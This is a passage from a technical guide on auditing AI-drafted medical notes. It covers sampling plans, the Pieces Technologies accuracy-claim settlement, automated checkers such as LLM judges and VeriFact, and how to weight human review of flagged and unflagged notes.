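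If the clinic required a perfect sample instead of tolerating three errors, a lot with a 1% error rate would fail 76% of the time, and the clinic would end up reading nearly everything. A smaller sample that still tolerates three errors lets far more bad lots through. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plan with 52 items and an acceptance number of three, under which a lot passes 74% of the time at a 5% defect rate and 22% of the time at 10%.

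By convention, designers choose a plan that fails a good lot at most 5% of the time and passes a bad one at most 10% of the time. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that other values can make sense when mistakes have serious consequences. For serious errors in medical records, a 10% chance of passing a bad lot seems high. A hospital also has to allow for errors its reviewers miss. If they catch only 60% of errors, the chance of passing a lot with a 5% error rate rises from 8% to about 42%.

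Acceptance sampling fits medical text imperfectly. A factory can hold each lot in the warehouse until the inspector has finished, but a note enters the record as soon as the clinician signs it, and other doctors may act on it the same day. By the time a weekly lot fails, some harm may already have happened. The hospital should therefore look for the cause as well as correct the notes, and perhaps turn off drafting in that clinic.

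### Stopping early

Reviewers who find five serious errors in the first 20 notes don't need to read the other 114 to know that the lot has failed. Several kinds of sampling plan let reviewers stop early in such cases.

In a double plan, reviewers start with a smaller sample and read a second one only if the result is unclear. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a version for the same lot of 1,000. Reviewers read 88 notes, pass the lot if at most one is faulty and fail it if four or more are. With two or three faulty notes, they read another 88 and pass the lot if the two samples together contain no more than four faulty notes. The chance of passing a lot with a 5% error rate is still 7.8%, but a lot with a 1% error rate now takes 106 readings on average instead of 134.

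Sequential sampling goes further. Reviewers weigh the evidence after every note and stop as soon as it clearly favours one of two rates, here 1% or 5%. The limits below come from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a standard method, with a 5% risk of failing a good lot and a 10% risk of passing a bad one.

| Faulty notes so far | Fail the lot if this happens within the first | Pass the lot after |
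|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 55 notes |
| 1 | – | 95 notes |
| 2 | 9 notes | 135 notes |
| 3 | 49 notes | 175 notes |
| 4 | 90 notes | 215 notes |

Reviewers can stop if the first 55 notes are clean. This will happen 58% of the time when the true error rate is 1%. On average they read about 81 notes when the rate is 1% and about 58 when it is 5%. With looser limits they could stop sooner. Schenkelberg, on the site Accendo Reliability, says 37 clean items are enough to pass a lot if the risks are 10% and 20%.

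ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), an international standard, puts the largest saving from sequential plans at 85%, for very good lots, compared with 37% for double plans. It recommends sequential plans only when checking an item is expensive compared with the overheads. A note that takes six minutes to read and a second to fetch meets that condition.

The method has some drawbacks:

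- Some lots take longer than under the fixed plan, because the count can stay between the two limits for a long time. The standard therefore sets a maximum number of items in advance.
- Managers can't know beforehand how many hours of reviewing a lot will take.
- Reviewers have to read the notes in random order. If they start with one clinic's notes, they may pass the whole lot before reaching the clinic with the problem.
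- The hospital must choose the plan before it starts. ISO forbids switching plans partway through a lot, since a team that can change the rules after seeing the results can drastically change the chance that a bad lot passes.

Errors also tend to cluster within a note. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British edition of the standard, advises classifying each item as sound or faulty, and ignoring how many faults it has, when one fault may share a cause with others. The plans above therefore count faulty notes rather than errors.

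Stopping the audit early gives the hospital a less precise estimate of its error rate. Fifty-five clean notes are compatible with an error rate of up to 5.3%, so passing the lot doesn't show that the rate is 1%. A hospital that wants to track its error rate over time should use a fixed sample size.

### Testing an advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with the company over its claims about accuracy. According to the press release (Texas Attorney General, 2024), the company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

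The attorney general concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate", but the press release gives no alternative figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had communicated its accuracy correctly. The settlement, which included no financial penalty, therefore doesn't establish the real rate, but we can work out what evidence the advertised rate would need.

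By the detection formula, reviewers would have to check 299,572 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If they found one, they would have to check about 474,000 in total. The physicians in the study by Croxford and colleagues took about ten minutes to read a patient's notes and check the summary. At that pace, 299,572 summaries would take nearly 50,000 hours, or about 35 years for one reviewer who reads six hours a day. If the reviewer caught only 60% of severe hallucinations, the audit would need more summaries and take 58 years.

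Pieces had enough summaries for such a test, but reading them is the obstacle. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million, of which fewer than 54 would contain a severe hallucination at the advertised rate.

The company's earlier claim was much easier to test. In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%. By that November, Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems* quoted the company's rate as "under 0.001%", a hundred times lower. Finding no severe hallucinations in 2,995 summaries would support the August figure, and one reviewer could check that many in a little over four months.

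Those summaries would have to come from different patients, or the audit would need a correction for clustering. In August 2023 Pieces had written a million summaries for 72,000 patients, about 14 each. A false statement in one summary may well reappear in the same patient's next one. If auditors read all 14 summaries for each patient and *r* were 0.1, the design effect would be 2.3.

A company can also arrive at a very low rate without reading many summaries, by dividing the number of errors users report by the number of summaries the software has written. Suppose that 0.1% of 5.4 million summaries, or 5,400, contained a severe hallucination, and that users reported 1% of those. The company would count 54 and calculate a rate of 1 in 100,000. This example is hypothetical and is not a claim about what Pieces did.

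Under the settlement, Pieces must disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy metric it advertises. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Rangel (2024) writes in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that these duties run through 2029.

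If a vendor discloses how it measured its error rate, a buyer can see whether people read a random sample or just counted complaints. The buyer can then divide three by the advertised rate to find the fewest error-free documents that would support it, and ask the vendor how many it has checked.

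## Can software check every document first?

At six minutes per note, two reviewers who each read for 120 hours a month could check 2,400 notes, or 12% of the 20,000 in the earlier example. A hospital could instead use automated pre-screening, in which software checks every note and people read only a chosen part. This works best for detecting statements that the source contradicts. Current checkers are much worse at detecting missing information, and when serious errors are rare, most of their flags can be false alarms.

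### Scoring a whole note

The simplest checker is an LLM judge, a language model told to assess text that another model wrote. It receives the note, the transcript or chart, and a review standard, and returns a verdict or a score. The hospital picks a threshold and sends any note that scores below it to a person.

A language model used as a judge can closely match clinicians' scores on summaries. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test in which Croxford and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini score summaries of patient records on their nine-item scale. The intraclass correlation between the judge's scores and the clinicians' was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the median difference was zero. The judge took 22 seconds per summary and the physicians about ten minutes. At those rates, 20,000 summaries would take the judge about 122 hours of computing,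 which can run in parallel, and physicians about 3,333 hours.

This is good evidence that a judge can track average quality or compare two versions of a tool, but weaker evidence that it can find the one summary with a wrong dose. The main outcome in the team's preprint, *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, was agreement between scores, not the share of faulty summaries the judge would flag. Scales like the one the clinicians used can give a high score to a text with a serious error, and a judge that reproduces clinicians' scores will also reproduce this weakness.

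A hospital that already grades its own documents could train a model on the grades. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, did this with 1,876 discharge summaries, training models to recognise content that clinicians had graded as perfect. Such a model learns the local standard, so it is likely to miss the problems that the graders tend to overlook.

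### Checking one statement at a time

A score for the whole note doesn't tell the reviewer where to look. VeriFact, a system from Stanford, checks a hospital-course summary claim by claim. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe the following steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. The software splits the patient's notes into facts in the same way and stores them.
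3. For each claim, a search finds the most relevant facts in the notes.
4. A judge compares the claim with those facts, labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", and gives a reason.

In one example, the summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. The nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, and VeriFact marked the claim as not supported. A reviewer who receives that claim with the nursing notes can check it in seconds.

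The team tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 intensive-care patients. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final dataset, which contains 13,070 statements from summaries written by clinicians and by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each statement, the majority label became the reference, and other clinicians resolved three-way splits. In the published result, reported in HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), VeriFact agreed with the reference on up to 93.2% of statements, while clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%.

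VeriFact's 93.2% puts it roughly level with a single clinician, which is impressive. The preprint presents a similar gap as a sign that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician, but I don't think it shows that, because the two figures measure different things. If two clinicians each give the right label 94% of the time and err independently, they will agree with each other only about 88% of the time (0.94 × 0.94).

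Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well software catches errors, because most statements are correct. In the preprint's sample summary, VeriFact found support for 27 of 30 claims. If those labels were right, software that approved every claim would have scored 90% agreement without catching any errors.

The clinicians rarely agreed on which claims in the model's summaries were unsupported. When at least one of the three called a claim unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. A two-to-one split gives 33%, because only one of the three pairs agrees, so all three can seldom have called the same claim unsupported. The clinicians' judgments are the reference for testing the checker, and they are least certain for unsupported claims, where a hospital most needs to know how well the checker works.

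False alarms also add up over a document. If the checker wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, independently of each other, a summary with 30 correct claims has a 60% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.97<sup>30</sup>).

This kind of checking would be very slow for people to do. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the 13,290 statements in the preprint's version of the dataset, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, one person would need 73 minutes to check a summary with 30 claims.

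VeriFact has several other limits:

- A claim that the model loses when splitting the text never gets checked. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that models differ widely at this step, with Llama-3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. VeriFact used a later Llama model.
- The patient's record may be incomplete or wrong, as HLTH points out, so an error already in the chart will look supported.
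- CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* reports that the study covered summaries from only one model and one way of producing them.
- VeriFact checks only the claims that a summary makes, so it can't detect an omission.

### Checklists and rubrics

A checklist gives the judge specific questions to answer about each note. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) built one from clinicians' comments on about 22,000 notes by a commercial scribe. A language model turned the comments into yes/no questions about the assessment and plan, such as whether the note gives a timeline for follow-up. The team then merged duplicates and removed questions that didn't apply to every visit. Several team members work for the scribe vendor Abridge.

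They also tested whether a judge could apply each question. They took ten good notes per question, had a model rewrite them to fail it, and dropped the question if the judge detected fewer than 70% of the failures. This is a sensible step for any hospital that writes its own checklist, because a judge can answer a question badly even when the question is clear to a doctor.

The final 25 questions worked better than ten that a model had written without the comments. Scores on the 25 fell more when the team deleted sentences or added irrelevant ones, and in 109 pairs of notes, the ones experts preferred scored significantly higher on average. The 25 questions also predicted clinicians' star ratings with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for the ten. However, that test matched the questions to clinicians' written comments, not to the notes, so it doesn't show that the questions can predict a rating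 from the note alone.

A general checklist can't include facts about a particular patient. A note with the wrong follow-up date would still pass a check for whether it gives a timeline, and no item would cover this patient's reaction to clindamycin.

Case-specific rubrics solve this by setting separate criteria for each consultation. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. Each clinician read the transcript and chart, compared three to five AI notes, and picked the best and worst. They then wrote weighted criteria for a good note, and a model applied those criteria. Canvas Medical, which makes the scribe tested in the study, funded the work and employs some of the authors.

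A note's score is the share of the rubric's total points that it earns. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recording a penicillin allergy, 3 for recording a new dose and 2 for not repeating old history. A note that fails only to record the allergy scores 50%.

The team accepted a rubric only if the clinician's preferred note outscored the worst one in every combination of three scoring runs. Of 5,797 rubrics created, 3,060 passed. Across the accepted rubrics, the median gap between the two notes was 83 percentage points. This gap is not decisive evidence for the rubrics, because the team had selected them for separating those same notes.

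A more informative test is whether two rubrics for the same case rank ten other notes in the same order. The team measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each case.

| Versions of the scribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and a model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
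| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

The model's rubrics caught up mainly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. In the later versions most notes scored close to 100%, which made them hard to rank. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the model's agreement with clinicians rose slightly, whereas a harder task alone should have lowered it. Even so, at a tau of 0.42, two rubrics order only about 71% of pairs of notes the same way.

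A clinician took 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, which costs $29.50 at $100 an hour, while the model's rubrics cost about $0.02 each. Because writing a rubric takes a clinician about three times as long as the six minutes assumed for checking a note, clinicians' rubrics don't make sense for screening new notes. They do make sense for a fixed set of test cases that a hospital reruns after every update.

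The same applies to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), in which clinicians name the key facts for each case and several models vote on whether a summary includes them. Model-written rubrics are cheap enough to produce for every note, but in the study by Shah and colleagues they had only four to six criteria each and didn't have to pass the best-and-worst test.

### Disagreement between speech recognition systems

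All the checkers described so far assume the transcript or chart is correct. A hospital can find doubtful passages in a transcript without listening to the whole recording by running several speech recognition systems on the same audio and seeing where they disagree. In *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) tested this with eight systems on just over eight hours of medical lectures from YouTube. They lined up the eight transcripts word by word and counted how many systems agreed on each word. One person then corrected the transcripts while listening to the audio.

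| Flag a word if at most | Words flagged | Errors found | Flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 systems agree | 2.8% | about 25% | 56% |
| 5 of 8 systems agree | 18.1% | 81.9% | about 29% |
| 6 of 8 systems agree | 28.6% | 93.7% | about 21% |

The method clearly beats checking words at random, but finding nearly all the errors still means checking many words. In a ten-minute clip of about 1,560 words, the loosest threshold would flag nearly 450. Some flags mark harmless differences, such as one system writing "high blood pressure" and another "hypertension".

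Comparing the eight systems' outputs would miss 78 of the 4,914 errors (1.6%), because all eight made the same mistake. The share could be higher in a clinic, where people interrupt each other and rooms are noisy. Karbalaie and colleagues call their results optimistic for this reason.

The method also needs the audio and tests only transcription, the first stage of producing a note. In the wrist-brace consultation described earlier, the transcript was correct, but the scribes still recorded the wrong splint.

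### Why judges miss omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also conducted the census of three scribes, tested whether judges can find missing information. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact that the other contained. In the other 202, one note had an added or altered fact.

The team compared 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The team therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes against these lists and then removed one fact at a time. Removing a fact was hard because notes repeat facts, and only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of one passed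 the team's checks.

They tried eight versions of an ordinary judge, all using the same OpenAI model. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each pair, a version earned one point for scoring the flawed note lower and half a point for a tie, so guessing would earn 50%.

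With added or altered content, the eight versions earned 79% to 94%. With omissions they earned 50% to 63%.

Even these low figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has no perfect copy of each note for comparison. On single notes, the version that caught the most omissions flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of clean notes. The version with the best paired result flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

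The team's explanation is that an omission leaves no phrase in the note for the judge to compare with the transcript. The judge can check an invented rash this way, but to detect a missing allergy it would first have to identify the allergy. The physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues also missed many omissions, but Fox and colleagues report that these physicians caught them about as often as other errors. The judge's and physicians' tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

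Changing the instructions did little. One judge's prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but telling the judge to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, with a 12.1% false-alarm rate. Software that automatically rewrote and tested prompts found no lasting improvement at the original settings, which did not let the judge reason before answering.

### Listing the facts first

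The team solved the problem by replacing "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about specific facts, which it did in two ways.

The first is a pipeline. A model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. The judge then looks for each remaining fact in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission (72 of 293) and 2.7% of clean notes (3 of 112).

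The second is a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and then check them. The prompt-rewriting software had already produced this prompt, but it had failed because the judge was not allowed enough reasoning to carry out the steps. When the team let the judge reason at length and flagged any note scoring below 10 out of 10, the judge caught 36.9% of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

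Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts accounted for about a third of the improvement in paired results, and making it answer separately for each fact accounted for the rest. How the software combines the answers also matters. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. On a subset of the notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms.

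The single prompt costs about 5 cents per note and the pipeline 45 cents, or roughly $900 and $9,000 a month for 20,000 notes. A clinician at $100 an hour, spending six minutes on each note, would cost $10 per note. The pipeline costs more than the single prompt, but its flags are more useful because they identify the missing fact, such as the clindamycin allergy, so the reviewer knows what to look for. The single prompt returns only a score.

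The test may favour the pipeline, because the team used lists of facts both to build the flawed notes and to check them. This is less of a concern because another fact-by-fact checker with different prompts gave similar paired results. A physician on the author team also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. This adds only weak support, because it rests on ten selected notes and one author's judgment.

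Both methods still miss most omissions. They do especially badly when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. The pipeline is also poor at spotting added or altered content, because an invented finding doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital that uses it needs another checker for unsupported content.

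### When most flags are false alarms

A checker can catch every error and still waste most of the reviewers' time. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, July 2026) studied answers to clinical questions, not notes. It used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to identify answers that were unsafely confident given the information available. Physicians then reviewed 120 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels.

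The judge flagged 44% of the answers as unsafe (about 53), while the physicians' majority rated 6.7% unsafe (8). The judge flagged all 8 of these, so its sensitivity was 100%, but only 8 of its 53 flags (15%) were correct. The other 45 were false alarms, out of 112 answers that the physicians considered safe.

The positive predictive value (15% here) depends on the sensitivity *s*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the share *p* of documents with an error:

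*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to three checkers. The first column uses Afrasyab's estimates from a second set of 66 answers that included more unsafe ones (100% sensitivity and a 45% false-alarm rate). The second uses the pipeline's results on the test notes. The third uses the single prompt's results on real scribe notes after the team reset its threshold (32.2% sensitivity and a 5.2% false-alarm rate).

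| Documents with an error | Afrasyab's judge | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 80% | 73% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 41% |
| 2% | 4% | 16% | 11% |

These checkers detect different things, so the columns can't be used to rank them. When 6.7% of documents have an error, even a checker that catches every error can wrongly flag at most about 7% of the error-free documents if half its flags are to be right. When 1% of documents have an error, that limit falls to about 1%.

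The workload grows as well. If a checker flagged 44% of 20,000 notes, people would have to read 8,800 of them. At six minutes each, that would take 880 hours, which is a month's work for more than seven reviewers at 120 hours each. Most of the notes they read would be fine.

A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, called far fewer of the same answers unsafe. In 46 cases where only the first judge had flagged the answer, the two physicians whose reviews Afrasyab considered reliable agreed with Claude every time. Claude's false-alarm rate on the second set was about 2%. But it had scored only one answer there that the physicians considered unsafe, so nobody knows how many unsafe answers it would miss.

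The first judge's high sensitivity is also uncertain. It caught all six unsafe answers in the second set, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61%.

### Setting a threshold

Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much people can read. It also depends on the notes. Fox and colleagues ran three of their checkers on 261 real scribe notes from their census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error.

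| Checker | Test notes: omissions caught | Test notes: false alarms | Scribe notes: omissions caught | Scribe notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | – | – | 32.2% | 5.2% |

The old thresholds failed because real notes leave out more than the carefully completed test notes did. Nearly all the clean test notes had scored 10 out of 10 with the single prompt, but only 56% of the error-free scribe notes did. Some of the false alarms may be genuine omissions that the strict census missed, so the actual false-alarm rates could be lower.

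With a new threshold, the single prompt caught about as many omissions as the ordinary judge and raised half as many false alarms. The gain is useful but much smaller than expected from the test notes. The team didn't reset the pipeline's threshold, so its performance on real notes at an acceptable false-alarm rate is still unknown.

A hospital therefore has to set the threshold on its own notes:

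1. Draw a random sample and have reviewers check each note against its source, without seeing the software's scores.
2. Run the checker on the same notes and calculate its sensitivity and false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.
3. Choose the threshold that catches the most serious errors without flagging more notes than people can read.
4. Test that threshold on new notes. The single prompt's false-alarm rate was 2.1% on the 47 clean notes the team used to choose its threshold, and 6.2% on the full set of 112.

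Reviewers can estimate the false-alarm rate from fairly few notes because most notes are clean, though 7 false alarms in 112 notes still leave a range of 3% to 12%. Estimating sensitivity takes more reading. If 2% of notes contain a serious error, reviewers have to read about 2,500 to find 50 faulty ones. Using planted errors is quicker, but the results above show that a checker can behave quite differently on real notes.

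The hospital should repeat the process when the vendor updates the scribe, when clinicians change their templates, or when the judge's underlying model changes. Afrasyab's results suggest that even a change of writing model matters, so a threshold that suits one vendor's notes could be badly wrong for another's. The first judge called answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash unsafe 54 percentage points more often than Claude did, but the gap was only 5 points for answers from Grok 4.3.

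### Shared blind spots

A model may repeat its own mistakes when it checks its work. If it misreads "D/C" as "discharge" when writing a summary, it may well misread it the same way when comparing the summary with the chart, and so miss the error. The risk is greatest when the same model writes and checks, as in the VeriFact preprint, where one Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. Giving the model different instructions for each role doesn't fill gaps in its knowledge.

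As with human readers, a second checker helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. In the speech study, the two oldest systems, which have similar designs, tended to do badly on the same clips, while the full set of eight varied much more. There is less direct evidence for clinical notes. Afrasyab's OpenAI judge called 46% of GPT-5.5's ordinary answers unsafe and only 12% of Grok's, so it didn't obviously favour its own family. It may still have done so, because nobody knows the true rate of unsafe answers for each model.

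Using a checker from a different model family is a simple precaution, but it doesn't make the checker independent. When Fox and colleagues replaced their OpenAI judge with one from Google, the new judge did better on some measures but still scored far lower on omissions (55% to 68%) than on added or altered content (95% to 96%). Models from different companies may share a weakness because they have similar designs and learn from similar text.

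If the model that writes a document and all the software that checks it make the same error, only an outside check can reveal it. Karbalaie and colleagues recommend regular random checks of the passages on which all their systems agree. For clinical notes, that means having people compare some of the notes the software has passed with the original recording or chart.

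## How should automated scores guide human review?

A hospital that scores every note with software still has to choose which notes people read. If it wants to correct as many errors as possible, reviewers should concentrate on the notes that the software flags. If it wants to estimate the error rate, they also need to read a random sample of the notes that the software passes.

### Finding errors and estimating their rate

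Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 notes and its software flags 8% of them. Reviewers read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged notes, chosen at random within each group.

| | Notes | Read | Serious errors found | Estimated notes with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 320 |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 92 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 82 | 412 |

The estimate is 412 notes with a serious error, or 4.1%. The software never flagged 92 of these, or 22%.

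Flagged notes are the best place to look for errors to correct. At six minutes per note, reviewers find one error for every 15 minutes spent on flagged notes and one for every ten hours spent on unflagged notes.

But a hospital that reads only flagged notes can't work out its overall error rate. In this example, it would know about roughly 320 faulty notes. The overall rate would be 3.2% if the software had missed nothing, and 7.8% if 5% of the unflagged notes had an error. Trends would be misleading too. If the hospital set the software to flag more notes, reviewers would find more errors even if the notes had not got worse. If an update made the scribe omit allergies and the software couldn't detect this, reviewers would find the same number of errors even though the notes had got worse.

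When reviewers read notes from both groups, the hospital has to weight the results, as with any stratified sample. Each flagged note they read represents 4 flagged notes (800 ÷ 200), and each unflagged note represents 46 unflagged ones (9,200 ÷ 200). The weighted total is 80 × 4 + 2 × 46 = 412.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

If reviewers had found three errors among the unflagged notes instead of two, the estimate would have risen by 46 notes. One more error among the flagged notes would have added only 4. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged group, although it contains less than a quarter of the errors.

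The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. Each group contributes *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to its square, where *W* is the group's share of all notes, *p* its error rate and *n* the number read:

- Flagged: 0.08² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200 = 0.0000077
- Not flagged: 0.92² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 200 = 0.0000419

The sum is 0.0000496, and its square root is 0.0070, so the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The unflagged notes contribute about 85% of the sum.

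The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 2.7% to 5.5%. This is less reliable than it looks, because the estimate for unflagged notes is based on only two errors. The exact interval for 2 in 200 is 0.1% to 3.6%, or 11 to 328 faulty notes among the 9,200 unflagged. The software's sensitivity, estimated at 78% (320 of 412 faulty notes), could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97%.

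*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in data on AI answers to general questions. In one test with 100 human ratings spread over ten groups, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

The next table shows what reviewers would get from 400 readings divided in other ways, if the rates of 40% and 1% are correct.

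| Flagged notes read | Unflagged notes read | Serious errors found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 160 | No estimate possible |
| 350 | 50 | 141 | 1.31 |
| 200 | 200 | 82 | 0.70 |
| 120 | 280 | 51 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 368 | 16 | 0.84 |
| Random sample that ignores the flags | | 16 | 0.99 |

The most precise split, 120 and 280, follows Neyman allocation, a standard rule that sets the number read from each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its human ratings. The even split is almost as precise and finds many more errors. Reading 350 flagged notes and 50 others gives a worse estimate than ignoring the software.

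Neyman allocation needs the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so a hospital has to guess them. Liu and colleagues tested a version that used the software's confidence as the guess. It reduced the mean squared error for 13 of 19 AI systems, by up to 49.5%, compared with sampling each group in proportion to its size. But for one system it increased the error by 71.7%. The software rated the answers in one group as almost certainly good, so the rule cut that group's human ratings from 25 to 5, although people judged 23% of those answers to be bad.

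When there are no past human ratings, Liu and colleagues recommend dividing the items into five to ten groups by score, sampling each group in proportion to its size and weighting the results. Here, proportional sampling gives the 32 and 368 split, which is safe but finds few errors. Once a hospital has evidence that its flags are informative, reading extra flagged notes is probably worthwhile.

With more time, the hospital can serve both aims well. One reviewer who reads 1,200 notes a month could check all 800 flagged notes and a random 400 of the rest. On average this would find about 324 of the 412 errors. Because every flagged note would be checked, the flagged group would no longer add sampling error, and the standard error would fall to about 0.46 points.

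### The NHS medication-review study

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, could find unsafe prescribing in the coded records of patients in north-west England. The study sampled from both flagged and unflagged groups. The model reviewed prescriptions rather than drafted text, but the sampling problem is the same.

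In one part of the study, the team ran the model on patients who met none of a set of established indicators of risky prescribing. A clinician then reviewed 50 randomly chosen patients the model had flagged and 50 it had not. After the team excluded patients with poor data, the analysis covered 51 flagged and 44 unflagged patients, so at least one patient apparently changed groups.

The clinician confirmed a problem in 46 of the 51 flagged patients (90%) and found none in the 44 unflagged patients. The model had flagged 46.3% of the larger sample, so about 42% of patients in that sample had a problem that needed action (0.463 × 0.90). The paper reports 41.5% as the population prevalence, but this figure describes only patients without an indicator, who made up about 96% of the test population.

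The paper also reports a sensitivity of 100% for this population. But finding no problems in 44 unflagged patients is compatible with a problem rate of up to 6.6% among all unflagged patients, which would put the sensitivity at about 92%. That would still be good, and the small sample matters little here because problems were so common. In the hospital example, a sample of 44 unflagged notes would be almost useless. Even if none had errors, there could still be about 600 faulty notes among the 9,200 unflagged ones, more than the estimated total for all 10,000.

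### Correcting the software's ratings

The calculations so far use the software only to sort notes into groups. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) also uses the software's ratings in the estimate. Kim objects to the common practice of checking that a model agrees with experts on a small sample, then discarding the experts' ratings and relying on the model.

Kim proposes a two-stage design. In the first stage, a model rates every item. In the second, people rate a sample that the investigator draws with known probabilities. The estimate combines both sets of ratings, using these quantities:

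- *N* is the number of items, all of which the model rates.
- *n* is the number that people rate.
- *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the human rating of item *i*, for example 1 for a serious error and 0 for none.
- *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the human rating that one would predict from the model's rating.
- *π*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of selecting item *i* for human rating.
- *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if a person rated item *i* and 0 otherwise.
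- *θ* is the average rating that people would give if they rated everything.

For an average, Kim's estimator of *θ* becomes

(1/*N*) Σ [*m*<sub>*i*</sub> + (*δ*<sub>*i*</sub>/*π*<sub>*i*</sub>)(*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*<sub>*i*</sub>)]

The first term in the brackets is the prediction for each item. The second corrects that prediction for items a person has checked, and gives more weight to those that had a low chance of selection.

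In the hospital example, a crude prediction is that every flagged note has a serious error and no other note does, which gives a total of 800. Reviewers found no serious error in 120 of the flagged notes they read, and each of these subtracts 4, or 480 in total. The two errors in unflagged notes add 46 each, or 92 in total. The corrected estimate is 800 − 480 + 92 = 412, the same as before, even though the predicted total was almost double that.

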